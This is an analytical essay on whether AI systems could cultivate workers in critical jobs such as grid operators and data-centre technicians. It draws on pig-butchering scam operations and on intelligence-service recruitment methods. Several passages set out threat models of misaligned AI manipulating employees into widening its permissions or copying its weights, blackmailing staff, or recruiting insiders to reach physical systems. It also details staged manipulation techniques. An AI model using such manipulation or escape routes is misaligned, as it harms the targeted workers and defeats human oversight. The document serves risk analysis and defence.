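# Long-con scams and spy recruitment as guides to whether AI could turn workers in critical jobs

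## Why anyone would cultivate a worker in a critical job

Cultivating someone means slowly building a relationship with them in order to ask for something later. Intelligence services cultivate officials and engineers with access to secrets, and fraud syndicates cultivate strangers with savings. Both keep up ordinary, friendly contact for weeks or months before making the request, and public records from the trials of spies and fraudsters describe their methods in detail.

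That record is now relevant to artificial intelligence because a large language model can keep up this kind of contact. Such a model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that has learned the patterns of language from a very large body of text and can therefore write and converse. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have begun to ask whether such a model could win over the people who run power grids, data centres and payment systems. It might do so on the orders of a criminal or a government, or in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it.

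### Insiders

Security specialists call a trusted person who misuses that trust an insider. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) uses the word for anyone who "betrays trust" through conduct that could do damage. (Paul Martin formerly headed the British body that advises on protecting national infrastructure.) An insider exploits, or intends to exploit, legitimate access to things an organisation values, such as its data, buildings, money or reputation, in ways that could cause harm. A guard who leaves a window open for a burglar is an insider, but the burglar is not, because the organisation never gave him access.

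Many insiders do not know what they are doing. *Insider threats in Cyber Security* (2019) quotes a working definition from CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, which also covers employees, contractors and business partners who cause harm "without malicious intent", or who make serious harm later substantially more likely. *What Do We Know About the Psychology of Insider Threats?* (2024), a review of the research, likewise separates malicious from non-malicious insiders by intention, and gives as a typical case an employee lured by an outsider into compromising the organisation.

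Martin and Mercer treat intention as a matter of degree and separately rate how much an outsider manipulates, directs or coerces the insider. They use these two scales to distinguish three kinds of insider.

- A witting insider knows that the act is illicit and does it anyway. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, began selling the names of the agency's Soviet sources to the KGB in 1985.
- An unwitting insider does harm without knowing it. In 2015 employees of Ukrainian electricity distributors opened email attachments that carried malware, and that December the attackers used the access they had gained to cut off about 225,000 customers.
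- A coerced insider knows, and acts under threat. In Belfast in December 2004 a gang held the families of two Northern Bank officials hostage while the officials went to work and helped to empty the vault.

A cultivated worker could help unknowingly, willingly or under threat. One worker may do a small favour for an online friend and never learn what it was for. Another may learn its purpose and go along with it, and a third may have confided things that the friend can now use as a threat.

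According to Martin and Mercer, most known insiders turned after they joined the organisation, and fewer joined with hostile intentions. They say the insiders who could do the most harm are those recruited and directed by a capable outside party, such as a hostile state. This suggests that an outsider would naturally approach an honest, settled employee, which limits what employers can achieve by screening new hires. Martin and Mercer caution that much of personnel security rests on thin evidence and that the most capable insiders may never be discovered, so counts of insider cases include only those who were caught.

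### Critical roles and the rules around them

A critical role is a job whose holder can, alone or with one colleague, interrupt or damage something that many people depend on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment written for governments, defines critical infrastructure as the organisations, facilities and systems of major importance to society, in sectors such as food, energy, transport and public administration. Most jobs in those sectors are not critical roles. A fairly junior shift worker at a power company could perhaps black out a city, but an accountant there could not.

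A control-room operator at an electricity or water utility can open switches or stop pumps many miles away. The operator is also the person who ought to notice when a reading looks wrong, and so can do harm by acting or by failing to act. Data-centre technicians have physical access to the servers. They replace drives, move cables and restart machines, and a defence that keeps out remote intruders is less effective against someone standing at the rack. A bank officer with payment authority can release a transfer that the bank may never get back.

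Many people outside the control room also have this kind of access. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), data centres, power grids and water systems all depend on the constant work of electricians, utility crews and field service workers. The commentary argues for bringing AI into maintenance, but the dependence it describes is hard to dispute.

Employers have long known that critical jobs carry temptation and risk. One of their protections is the two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to act together before a critical action can happen. In American nuclear weapons work, where the rule is best known, each person must understand the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong. Banks apply the same idea when they have one employee enter a large payment and another release it. A recruiter who has won over one worker still has to win over or fool the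 other.

A personnel reliability programme regularly checks whether people in sensitive posts are still fit to hold them. The US Department of Defense runs one for people who work with nuclear weapons. It screens candidates' health, conduct and finances before they start, and afterwards expects supervisors, colleagues and the workers themselves to report changes such as heavy drinking or mounting debt. A commander can take someone off the duty even if they have done nothing wrong. The programme tries to catch a change in a worker as it happens, whereas the two-person rule assumes that one worker may already have gone wrong.

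### Why an AI would need human hands

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "misaligned AI" for an AI system that acts on its own in pursuit of a goal contrary to the goals of its developers or users. Such a system need not be malicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent (software built on an AI model that acts over many steps with little supervision) to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old spot. Training had given it a goal close to the intended one, and the difference did not show until the coin moved. The worry is that the same thing could happen in a far more capable system, with a goal that matters more.

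Such a system would still be software, and Martin and Mercer note that AI systems have limited ability to act directly on physical objects and that most of their physical effects depend on something else, such as an infrastructure control system. If a goal required moving a cable, resetting a breaker by hand or letting a visitor through a locked door, the AI would need a robot or a person.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, is sceptical that AI could drive humans extinct, but he thinks an AI attempting it would need people's help. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he reports that he and two colleagues judged extinction very hard for an AI to cause, though not impossible. The AI would have to adopt extinction as its objective, gain control of the key physical systems, persuade humans to help while hiding its actions for long enough, and carry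 on without human support. Failing at any one of these would end the attempt. The team looked only at extinction. Causing a regional blackout or wrecking a water plant would be much easier, and the AI would not have to carry on without human support, since it could rely on people elsewhere. It would still need to reach a physical system, and recruiting somebody who works there is one way to do that.

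Recruiting a worker is only one way to reach a critical system. An AI that could break into the control system over the network would not need the operator. It would have the most reason to recruit one where a system has no outside connection, where a safety device works only by hand, or where it needs continuing physical work such as repairs. Where everything is online, a recruited worker would be helpful but not necessary.

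Software can already get people to do trivial physical work. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an AI agent with a payment card and an account on a labour-hire website gains "all the physical capabilities a human actor has access to", along with human senses. He describes RentAHuman, a platform on which AI agents post jobs for people. One posting from February 2026 sought somebody to meet the agent's user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Krook describes the userbase as experimental and reports that some users call the platform a scam, so it is better evidence that such hiring is possible than that it is becoming common. More importantly, he points out that people who take such jobs might not know that the job is part of a crime.

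People are cheap to hire for physical tasks, but a stranger cannot get into a switchroom. An AI would still lack a person who can do the physical work and has access. Only a small part of the population has both, which is why workers in critical roles come up in this literature as a chokepoint.

The same dependence also protects people. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, sets out the protection in a bargaining model. Call θ the fraction of its output that an AI could keep up if humans contributed nothing, so that θ is 0 for an AI wholly dependent on people and 1 for an AI that needs nobody. Call h the share of all resources that humans must receive to be as well off as they were before AI, and m the share that keeps human labour and infrastructure going. If the AI gives no weight to human welfare, a division that leaves both sides better off exists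 only when

θ < 1 − max(h, m).

Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.3 and m is 0.2. Then people keep their position as long as the AI would lose more than 30 per cent of its output without them. Once θ reaches 0.7, the AI does at least as well alone as under any division that people would accept as an improvement on the past.

In Mohseni's model, humans also have leverage from the damage they can do if bargaining fails. Even when the AI needs nothing from them, both sides can accept a division if humans could destroy a larger fraction of its output than the share h they require. In the example, they would again have to be able to destroy more than 30 per cent.

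Workers in critical jobs supply both kinds of leverage, since they keep the electricity and the machines running and could also switch them off. Most of Mohseni's results treat humanity as one party that bargains as a whole, but a single technician can give way without anyone else's agreement. People's collective protection therefore depends on the refusal of individual workers, who have names, shift patterns and perhaps loans to pay off. That makes them worth approaching as well as protecting.

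How long AI will depend on people for physical work is in dispute. Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that AI becomes less dependent on people as it grows more capable. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra describes the end point as self-sufficient AI, which together with factories, mines, chip plants and robots could maintain and expand itself even if every human died. Such an AI would have no reason to recruit a technician. Martin and Mercer think robots and drones are quickly giving AI the physical abilities it lacks. The worry about cultivation therefore applies to a period of unknown length in which AI systems converse well but cannot yet replace the people who do the physical work.

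Experts also disagree about whether AI systems will ever escape human control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some consider it implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction. The report lists persuasion and deception among the capabilities that would matter. Cultivation is a concern even if the doubters are right, because people can also direct AI systems at critical workers. Those workers might not be able to tell whether a person was directing the system.

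### Cultivation, phishing and bribery

Dassanayake and colleagues sort manipulation into three types. An AI could change a person's incentives with a reward or a threat, persuade them with good arguments or by playing on emotion and bias, or deceive them. The researchers are concerned that a misaligned system might manipulate employees of AI companies into widening its permissions or copying its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to an outside server. The same types apply to a power company with little change, and they help distinguish cultivation from two better-known methods.

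Phishing uses a single deceptive message, such as an email that appears to come from the IT department and asks for a password. It succeeds or fails within minutes, and each attempt costs almost nothing, so the sender can tolerate thousands of failures. A bribe is an immediate offer of money or some other benefit in return for the act. The person offering it has to reveal early that they want something improper, which gives the target a clear moment to refuse or call the security office.

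A recruiter who cultivates a worker first becomes a friend, a romantic partner, a professional contact or a sympathetic listener, and asks for something only when refusing would mean losing that relationship. Scam syndicates and intelligence services both break this process into recognisable stages. Early on there may be nothing to detect, because a conversation about football or a difficult boss contains no suspicious links for a filter to find.

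The methods mix in practice. Spies pay the sources they have cultivated, and Dassanayake and colleagues describe how an AI system could build trust with an employee over many interactions, draw out compromising information, and then use it for blackmail. Cultivation differs from the other methods in that the relationship comes before the request. Whether building the relationship first is worth the effort is disputed.

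### The question and three answers to it

Based on what scammers and spies have managed, there are three main views on whether AI could cultivate workers in critical jobs until those workers harm the systems they are responsible for.

One view is that AI will make cultivation take so little effort that a recruiter can try it on very many critical workers at once, and that a few successes would be enough. A more sceptical view is that remote recruiters can get people to run errands and commit petty crimes, but do not get trusted employees to commit serious sabotage where they work. The remaining view is that cultivation is unnecessary, because money and threats will turn a worker without any relationship.

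## How a long-con scam operation works

Romance-baiting, also called pig-butchering, is the fraud that most resembles cultivating a worker. A stranger strikes up a friendship or romance online, keeps it going for weeks or months, and then steers the victim into a fake investment, usually in cryptocurrency. Criminal syndicates in Southeast Asia run it with shifts, quotas and personnel departments, so it does not depend on any one swindler's talent.

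The most detailed inside account is *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a paper by Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 5 victims and 145 people who had worked in scam operations. Of the 145, 115 had been low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 had held more senior posts such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and field contacts, so the sample leans towards people who got out. They know the daily routine well, but trafficked workers may know little about what happens to victims after passing them on.

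### Hook, Line and Sinker

Gressel and colleagues divide the scam into three stages, which they call Hook, Line and Sinker.

The Hook is mass messaging followed by screening. Workers send large numbers of texts that seem to have reached the wrong person, or start conversations from dating and social media profiles set up with bought identities. If somebody answers, the worker keeps chatting and asking ordinary questions. A Malaysian survivor of a compound in Myawaddy, a town on Myanmar's border with Thailand, told the researchers that workers had to learn a person's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few conversations. The team then decided whether to continue.

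Scam workers screen people for money, judged by their occupation, lifestyle and assets, and for openness to manipulation, judged by signs such as loneliness, quick replies and a lack of suspicion. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep voicing doubts or never warm to the conversation, because the next stage takes too many hours of work to waste on someone who will not pay.

Scammers can do most of this without researching the target beforehand. The Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* (2026) describes a "scattergun" approach, in which scammers put scale ahead of precision and benefit from whatever stress or bereavement a target is going through. A researcher at the cybersecurity company Sophos, playing along with a scammer who called herself Harley, truthfully told her that he worked in cybersecurity. She seemed to care more about his age and whether he was alone,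 and she eagerly carried on when he said he was over 50 and lived alone.

A recruiter who wanted access to a power station would have to choose targets mainly by their jobs and accept people with no savings. The screening questions could stay almost the same, since scammers already ask about occupation and daily schedule.

Once someone looks promising, the worker suggests moving to an encrypted messaging app, saying it is more private. This takes the conversation away from the dating site or social network, whose fraud checks might have caught the scam.

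The Line is the long middle of the scam, in which workers build trust. For weeks or months they send frequent personal messages, so that the contact becomes part of the victim's day. They claim to share the victim's interests and values, and they tell a consistent but invented life story. The persona is usually attractive, wealthy and self-made. One survivor in Myawaddy played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry and longed for love. The bosses chose that industry because most men would not ask about the details, and the woman would not seem to be after their money. The worker brings up investment gradually, as advice from someone who has done well. If the victim asks for a video call, a stand-in may appear briefly, or the worker may use face-swapping software.

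The workers do not need to be charming. Another survivor described scripted dialogues to copy and paste, and lessons on giving the target "emotional value" and on a popular personality test. Syndicates can therefore put inexperienced people to work quickly and replace them without losing the method.

In the Sinker, the syndicate takes the money. Gressel and colleagues report that low-level workers must pass the victim to senior staff once they have won his trust. The senior operator introduces a fake trading platform, which shows the victim early gains and often lets him withdraw some real money. The operator then presses him for larger and more urgent investments. When the victim tries to withdraw a large sum, he runs into unexpected fees, a frozen account or system errors, and the operator keeps asking for more until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

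In all 145 accounts, specialists handle this stage. It is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of preparation. The operator has to improvise, notice changes of mood, answer resistance, and manage the fake platform at the same time. The scripts that novices use during the Line are presumably less useful once a victim begins to object.

The handover also suggests that the victim trusts the persona, which anyone with the chat history can play. Several workers may already have played it during the Line. An AI system could therefore help a recruiter without conducting the whole cultivation, by keeping up the friendship for two months and leaving the request to a person. But the syndicates' experience suggests that making the request is the hard part, and they do not trust most of their own workers with it.

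### Why victims keep paying

*Two victims on opposite sides of the global scam industry* (Associated Press, 2026) describes how Chris Colocousis, a divorced man in his sixties from Massachusetts, lost $400,000 that he thought he was investing with guidance from "Eliza", who had contacted him on Facebook. He had seen her on a video call. He said he was educated and that his flaw was "looking for a companionship".

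His account fits what Gressel and colleagues learned about the methods, but they interviewed only five victims, all from one Chinese support group. Most of what they report about victims' psychology comes from people trained to exploit it, so that material is good evidence of what syndicates believe works, but somewhat weaker evidence of what goes on in a victim's mind.

The early gains do the most to make the scheme believable. A cautious person might reasonably test an investment by putting in a small amount and trying to withdraw it. When the syndicate pays out, the victim has what looks like first-hand evidence that the platform is legitimate. The payment is small compared with what the syndicate hopes to collect later.

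The move to a private app and the daily messages tend to isolate the victim. A brother or colleague who heard about the investment might recognise the scam at once. The fewer people who know, the more the victim relies on the scammer's opinion of the scheme. Shame also helps to keep the investment secret. Colocousis said that most people, on hearing that somebody has fallen for a scam, wonder how anyone could be so stupid. A victim who expects that reaction has a reason to stay quiet when doubts begin.

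Victims make later payments partly because of what they have already spent, which economists call a sunk cost. In one real exchange that Gressel and colleagues reproduce, a victim had deposited 80,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency that tracks the dollar, and could not afford the last 40,000. The victim then wrote "hello?" and got no reply.

It would be a mistake to treat such payments as pure irrationality. Suppose, for illustration, that paying another 40,000 would release the whole 120,000 if the platform were honest, and that refusing would forfeit the 80,000 already there. Let p be the victim's probability that the platform is honest. Paying then gains 80,000 with probability p and loses 40,000 with probability 1 − p, so it looks worthwhile whenever

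80,000p > 40,000(1 − p),

which means whenever p is above one third. A victim can strongly suspect fraud and still have a reason to pay. If the demand is a fee of 20 per cent on the balance, the threshold falls to one fifth. Sophos has often seen scammers demand a "tax" of that size before a withdrawal, and although the demand made many users suspicious, at least one victim's case went on past the payment. Refusing also means accepting that the companion was never real, which the sums leave out.

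Some of this would carry over to a worker in a critical job. A recruiter could begin by asking for harmless favours and thanking the worker generously, and each favour would make the next seem normal. But a scam victim believes throughout that he is making himself richer, while a control-room operator asked to open the wrong switch would have to overlook or excuse harm to other people. The record of investment fraud contains little about how someone comes to do that.

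### The people who send the messages

Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Some are purpose-built compounds with offices and dormitories, and others occupy former casinos or blocks of flats. One site may house several companies, each with divisions that specialise in particular scams.

The researchers mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, using floor plans sketched by trafficking victims and staffing data confirmed by personnel officers. About 87 per cent of the staff worked on the Hook and the Line. The other 40 or so ran the Sinker but also did the planning, money laundering and technical work, so the group that closed the fraud must have been smaller. The paper's abstract presents 87 per cent as the share of scam labour in general, which one division cannot establish. However, interviewees consistently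 described the same order of work, so it is plausible that a large majority of staff elsewhere also work on the early stages.

Many of these workers are prisoners. Syndicates lure people with false job offers, then hold them, beat them for missing quotas and push them into debt by charging inflated prices for their living expenses. One person told Gressel and colleagues about a charge for breathing the sea air. Arab News' *Scam centers in southeast Asia are on the rise despite crackdowns* (2025) cites estimates that 120,000 or more people are in forced scam work in Myanmar and another 100,000 in Cambodia, and reports working days of 12 to 16 hours.

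In the Associated Press's *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a man from southern India, described working as a captive in a compound in Myanmar, where he impersonated a 28-year-old Singaporean woman named Ella. He was told to make each victim fall in love within four days. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles while supervisors walked among the desks with electric batons. He said his captors beat him for being bad at scamming, and photographs show the marks. He paid more than $5,000 for his freedom.

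His figure gives a rough idea of how many relationships one recruiter can run at once. If he worked a shift of 12 to 16 hours and held 100 conversations, he had seven to ten minutes for each person. That is enough for a few affectionate messages, and doing more would probably require scripts and software. The four-day deadline is much shorter than the weeks or months that Gressel and colleagues describe for the Line. Perhaps it covered only the first attachment, after which somebody else took over, or perhaps his compound pushed people harder.

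Records that Koorimannil smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month. That is more than 1,600 a day, so the great majority could have received only an opening message or a short exchange.

The list of his targets included soldiers in Iraq, a port officer in Argentina, an engineer in Russia and a security guard in Poland, as well as a pastry chef, a tailor and a sheep farmer. Nothing suggests that the syndicate picked the port officer because of his job. It was after savings, and its cheap mass messaging reached people with access to important places by accident. It is unknown whether any of them lost money, let alone did anything at work for "Ella".

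### How much the scams take

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, as Koroleva reports in *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (2026). The estimate covers many kinds of scams, including romance-baiting. Koroleva adds that authorities and researchers have identified people from at least 80 countries and territories in the region's compounds.

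RTHK's *Online scam losses at least tripled to US$114b in 2025* (2026) compares the new estimate with UNODC's (2024) estimate of $18 billion to $37 billion for 2023. The top of the new range is about three times the top of the old one, but the bottom is only 2.4 times the old top. The earlier estimate also left out Australia and New Zealand, so some of the increase comes from counting more countries.

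News accounts of the UN report give the range without the method behind it. Nobody can count such losses directly, because many victims never tell the police. Analysts can start with reported losses and scale them up to account for the victims who stay silent. For example, *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026) gives $12.5 billion as the reported losses to all kinds of fraud in the United States in 2024. The Federal Trade Commission's estimate of the true cost that year, cited by the Associated Press, is nearly $200 billion, or about sixteen times as much. A modest change in the assumed rate of underreporting would therefore move the estimate by tens of billions of dollars.

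Another method is to multiply the number of scammers by what each brings in, but both numbers are guesses about places that outsiders rarely enter. The United States Institute of Peace estimated that Southeast Asian syndicates steal $64 billion a year worldwide, which the Stimson Center describes as conservative. If the 220,000 or so people in forced scam work in Myanmar and Cambodia took all of it, each would bring in about $290,000 a year. That seems high for workers who spend most of the day on strangers who never pay. Counting voluntary workers and compounds in other countries would lower the average, but nobody knows by how much.

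Gressel and colleagues cite research that traced more than $75 billion in cryptocurrency through accounts linked to scams over four years, or roughly $19 billion a year. Tracing probably misses a good deal, because it only finds money that passes through accounts already identified as linked to scams.

The estimates differ several-fold, but all are in the tens of billions of dollars a year. This is strong evidence that strangers can win enough trust online, without meeting people in person, to get them to hand over life-changing sums. It is much weaker evidence of how often an approach succeeds, because the total could come from a small share of very many targets.

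### What AI does in the compounds

From late 2024 into 2025, Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews. All 34 people they asked reported that their operations used ChatGPT every day. Workers used it to improve the tone of messages, translate, and draft replies from the victim's chat history, and they copied its output into the conversation by hand. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models for fear that the Chinese government was watching.

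Fewer than 35 per cent of the interviewees (at most 11 of the 34) described attempts to automate more of the work. Some syndicates had a model write many variations of the opening message, and some kept libraries of instructions that had worked well. A few tried having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once. No interviewee reported a fully automated Line, and the main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper.

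In 2023, AI writing could still expose a scammer. Sophos described a user who noticed a trace of it in a message, became suspicious and reported the fake investment app. Scam workers have since had time to learn the tools, and syndicates can buy software that hides much of the process.

Di Girolamo, working with the Associated Press, examined two sets of such software for C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks. Scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines had used the products, which the sellers marketed as tools for businesses expanding abroad. One of them, KT, connects to 14 social media platforms and translates more than 100 languages. It also includes a role-playing chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Users can give the chatbot facts about a profession, which it remembers and uses to suggest what someone in that profession might say. Koorimannil had to use KT, according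 to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1588* (2026).

The other set, 007TG, included a program that gathers conversations from 15 platforms on one screen and generates automatic replies. It also keeps a history of each target, as sales software does for customers, so that one scammer can hand a target over to another. A companion program monitored the workers' computers and used AI to write reports on their behaviour. Di Girolamo established what these products could do, partly from their source code, but had less evidence of how often compounds used each function. The 007TG business closed in December 2025, for reasons that remain unclear.

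With these functions, a scam worker no longer needs to know the victim's language, have a good memory or know anything about the job that the persona claims to have. The last of these matters for cultivating technical staff, because a false colleague has to talk convincingly about the work. The programs are still designed for a human workforce, however, as shown by the software that takes random pictures of employees' screens.

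By June 2026, according to the Associated Press (AP), many cybersecurity specialists feared that fully automated scams would soon be common. Ari Redbord of TRM Labs, a company that traces cryptocurrency, told the AP that "maybe you don't need human scammers anymore", describing where he thought the industry was heading. Gressel and colleagues also expect full automation eventually, although they think people will still handle the Sinker. In their seven-day experiment, volunteers trusted an AI partner more than a human one.

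The available evidence would be slow to reveal such a change. Interviews with escaped workers cannot uncover an operation that has no workers, and victims often cannot tell whether they were dealing with a person. Colocousis does not know whether he was talking to a woman, a man or ChatGPT. So the lack of a confirmed case from 2026 is some evidence that the change has not happened, but it would be stronger evidence if investigators had a reliable way of finding one.

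The syndicates' response to police pressure is more informative. Gressel and colleagues argued that raids would push them towards AI, because software doesn't need housing. But according to UN analysts cited in *U.N. reports Southeast Asia's criminal networks are using tech* (Associated Press, 2026), scam centres moved into villas and other smaller properties after the recent raids, and none of the operations stopped. Satellite images also show at least 25 new compounds in Myanmar since a crackdown in autumn 2025. So at least some syndicates were still paying to house people as of mid-2026.

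## How intelligence services recruit and run a person

Scam workers write to thousands of strangers and continue with whoever answers. An intelligence officer usually starts with what the service wants, such as a file or a laboratory's results, and then looks for people who can get it. There may be only a handful of them, so each refusal is a greater loss to the officer than to a scammer. Anyone who wanted help inside a particular power station would have the same problem.

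A case officer, or handler, recruits and directs human sources for an intelligence service. Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's own journal, describes the work as a cycle of six steps. The officer spots people with access, assesses them, develops a relationship, makes the pitch (the open request to spy), handles the recruit, and then passes the recruit to a colleague or ends contact. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, taught much the same order in *The Practice of Recruiting Americans in the USA and Third Countries* (Bruslov, Skvortsov and colleagues), a top-secret training manual that a Western service obtained and the CIA later released in translation.

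### Spotting and assessing

In spotting, the officer learns who has access. Bruslov and colleagues listed obvious places to look, such as the Pentagon and the CIA, but also trade unions, banks and students at institutions that supplied the government with staff. Rank matters little, and The Interpreter's *Notes on Recruitment of Agents’ Networks* (2018), English notes on a 1969 KGB manual, lists coders, secretaries, couriers and typists as people to recruit because they have access to classified papers.

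Spotting potential sources can be quick. One KGB officer needed sources among diplomats and knew only an elderly journalist. He offered a prominent Frenchman the editorship of a new diplomatic magazine. Within six weeks the magazine had reached every embassy and mission, and the editor could use his business card to get into them.

During assessment, the officer finds out whether the person has access to the material and what might induce them to hand it over. The officer looks into their politics, debts, family, temperament and grievances, preferably without the person noticing. Officers probably reject most candidates at this stage. *Clearance Holders*, a guide for Americans with security clearances, describes officers narrowing a large number of contacts to one or two who may be open to recruitment. The people they reject never learn of it, so an outsider cannot work out what share of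 candidates become recruits.

### Developing and pitching

Development seems to take the longest. The KGB expected its officers to learn about a target's interests, family and ambitions over "months or even years", according to ClearanceJobs' *What a Declassified KGB Manual Reveals About Recruiting Americans* (2026). Olson, a CIA veteran, told NBC New York that development can take several meetings, perhaps at a gym, dinner party or bar. He called the result a "false friendship" because the officer has an ulterior motive from the start. Some officers now make the first contact on a professional networking site.

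During development the officer also learns whether the person will agree to small requests. Burkett's classic example is a request for the office's internal telephone directory. The directory has little value, but someone who has handed over one non-public document will find the next request less strange.

*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017), a study for the US Defense Department, describes a fairly fast case. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman working for Chinese intelligence, met the Pentagon weapons analyst Gregg Bergersen at a party in 2006. Kuo paid for restaurants, trips and gambling in Las Vegas, and talked of making Bergersen a partner in a consulting firm. He first asked for publicly available reports and later for classified ones. The FBI arrested both men in February 2008, at most about two years after they met.

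An officer should have a good idea of the answer before making the pitch. The US Defense Security Service warned that by then officers are "relatively confident" of cooperation and that the target probably senses something dubious (ClearanceJobs, 2017). The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's wartime predecessor, taught its officers to sound people out with half-suggestions and to leave themselves a way out if the person refused.

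The caution makes sense, because a refusal is much more dangerous for an intelligence officer than for a scam worker. If the target reports the approach, the officer could be arrested or expelled.

### MICE and RASCLS

Officers commonly use the acronym MICE (money, ideology, compromise and ego) to explain why people spy. Charney (2014), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, traces its first appearance in print to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected.

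Burkett gives examples of people who spy because of money, ideology, compromise or ego. Pyotr Popov, a Soviet military intelligence officer, sold secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953 to support both a wife and a mistress. Ana Montes, an American defence analyst, spied for Cuba out of conviction for more than 16 years without a salary. Compromise covers people who spy because somebody has a hold over them, sometimes through sexual blackmail. Ego covers people such as an officer passed over for promotion, who may want recognition or revenge.

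Burkett thinks MICE explains how people start spying better than why they carry on for decades. He also thinks it does practical harm, because officers who look for weaknesses come to see their recruits as flawed people who need controlling. His alternative, RASCLS, takes six principles of influence from the psychologist Robert Cialdini:

- Reciprocation: people try to repay favours. An officer who helps with a visa has a reason to meet again and, later, to ask for something.
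- Authority: people defer to those who seem to have standing, so officers present themselves as successful or well connected.
- Scarcity: an opportunity seems more valuable when it may soon disappear.
- Commitment and consistency: people try to act in line with what they have already said and done, as with the telephone directory.
- Liking: people warm to those who resemble them and who flatter them.
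- Social proof: people take their cue from others, so an officer may mention recruits who made the same choice.

MICE and RASCLS are less opposed than Burkett suggests. MICE describes what the recruit wants, while RASCLS describes how the officer gets the recruit to agree. A man in debt might well take money from an officer he likes but refuse it from one he distrusts.

Burkett says that decades of psychological experiments support RASCLS, but it is unclear how far they apply to espionage. His example is a Boy Scout who offered Cialdini a five-dollar circus ticket and, when Cialdini hesitated, sold him two chocolate bars for a dollar each. Buying unwanted chocolate doesn't carry the risk of prison that spying does. Burkett also applies the principles to famous cases in hindsight. He says that Popov was drawn to his handler, George Kisevalter, partly because Kisevalter reminded him of his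 older brother. This may be true, but the six principles are so broad that they would fit almost any successful recruitment. Burkett doesn't compare officers trained in RASCLS with those trained in MICE.

### What the records of caught spies show

Herbig's study covers 209 Americans who committed espionage or related offences from 1947 onwards. Its tables record how 207 of them began. Added together, the tables show 120 volunteers (58 per cent), 30 people recruited by friends or relatives, and 57 recruited by foreign intelligence services.

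So nobody had cultivated most of these spies before they offered their services, though cultivation could still follow. Aldrich Ames of the CIA walked into the Soviet embassy intending to make a single sale for $50,000, but the KGB kept him spying for nine years.

The raw count probably understates what recruiters achieve, because volunteers are easier to catch. Fischer's *Espionage by the Numbers* analysed 148 American cases up to 1998, many of which must also be in Herbig's study. The authorities caught almost 40 per cent of the volunteers before they could pass anything, but only 7 per cent of the recruited spies. At those rates, about 52 of the 87 volunteers and 49 of the 53 recruits passed secrets. But friends or relatives had brought in 24 of the 53 recruits, so foreign services had recruited fewer than a third of the successful spies. Neither study includes spies who were never caught,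 and they may include a larger share of carefully handled recruits.

Money is the most common motive in both studies. Herbig judged it the sole or main motive of 44 per cent of those who began before 1980, 63 per cent of those who began in the 1980s and 37 per cent of those who began later. In the last group, loyalty to another country or cause was nearly as common, at 35 per cent, and 68 per cent received no payment, some because they were acting from conviction and others because the authorities stopped them before they were paid.

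Fischer also counted ingratiation, the wish to please somebody. It was a motive for 15 of the 25 spies recruited by friends or relatives, but for only one of the 30 recruited by a foreign service. (The totals in Fischer's tables differ slightly.) This counts against the idea that an officer's friendship alone can turn a person. However, the researchers worked from press reports and trial records, and they may have recorded "money" where a recruit took money from somebody he also wanted to please. Herbig acknowledges that ranking motives is subjective and that spies tend to justify themselves after their arrest. In Bergersen's case, she ranks money first, followed by a wish to please his generous friend Kuo and the hope of a better career.

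Both studies cover only people involved in espionage or closely related offences, so they cannot show how often the same recruits would have agreed to break something.

### The Romeo operations

A honey trap uses a romantic or sexual relationship to recruit or compromise someone. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, under Markus Wolf, ran the best-documented ones during the Cold War. Its officers, whom Western writers call Romeos, courted West German women with access to secrets, many of them government secretaries.

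According to the CIA's *Romeo Spies*, the service screened out 99 per cent of candidates. Most of those who passed were between 25 and 35, well educated and well mannered. NZ Herald reports that Wolf's service often valued affability and emotional intelligence over good looks. Each man trained in espionage and took on a false identity. He learned the woman's likes, dislikes and weak points before arranging a meeting that seemed accidental.

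Like the scam syndicates, the service benefited from loneliness. Hans-Gert Lange, a spokesman for West German counter-intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that loneliness played a large role (*Anonymous Secretary Stars as Spy*).

Some of the relationships lasted for decades. The first Romeo, code-named Felix, waited at a bus stop until he met a secretary from the chancellery, the West German leader's office. They lived together for several years. A translator at the American embassy became engaged to her Romeo three months after they met in 1977. She saw him about once a month for 12 years and gave him thousands of secret documents. The KGB used the method too. Margret Höke, a secretary in the West German president's office, spied for her KGB lover for 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Secretary Who Spied for Soviets Gets Eight Yrs* (1987).

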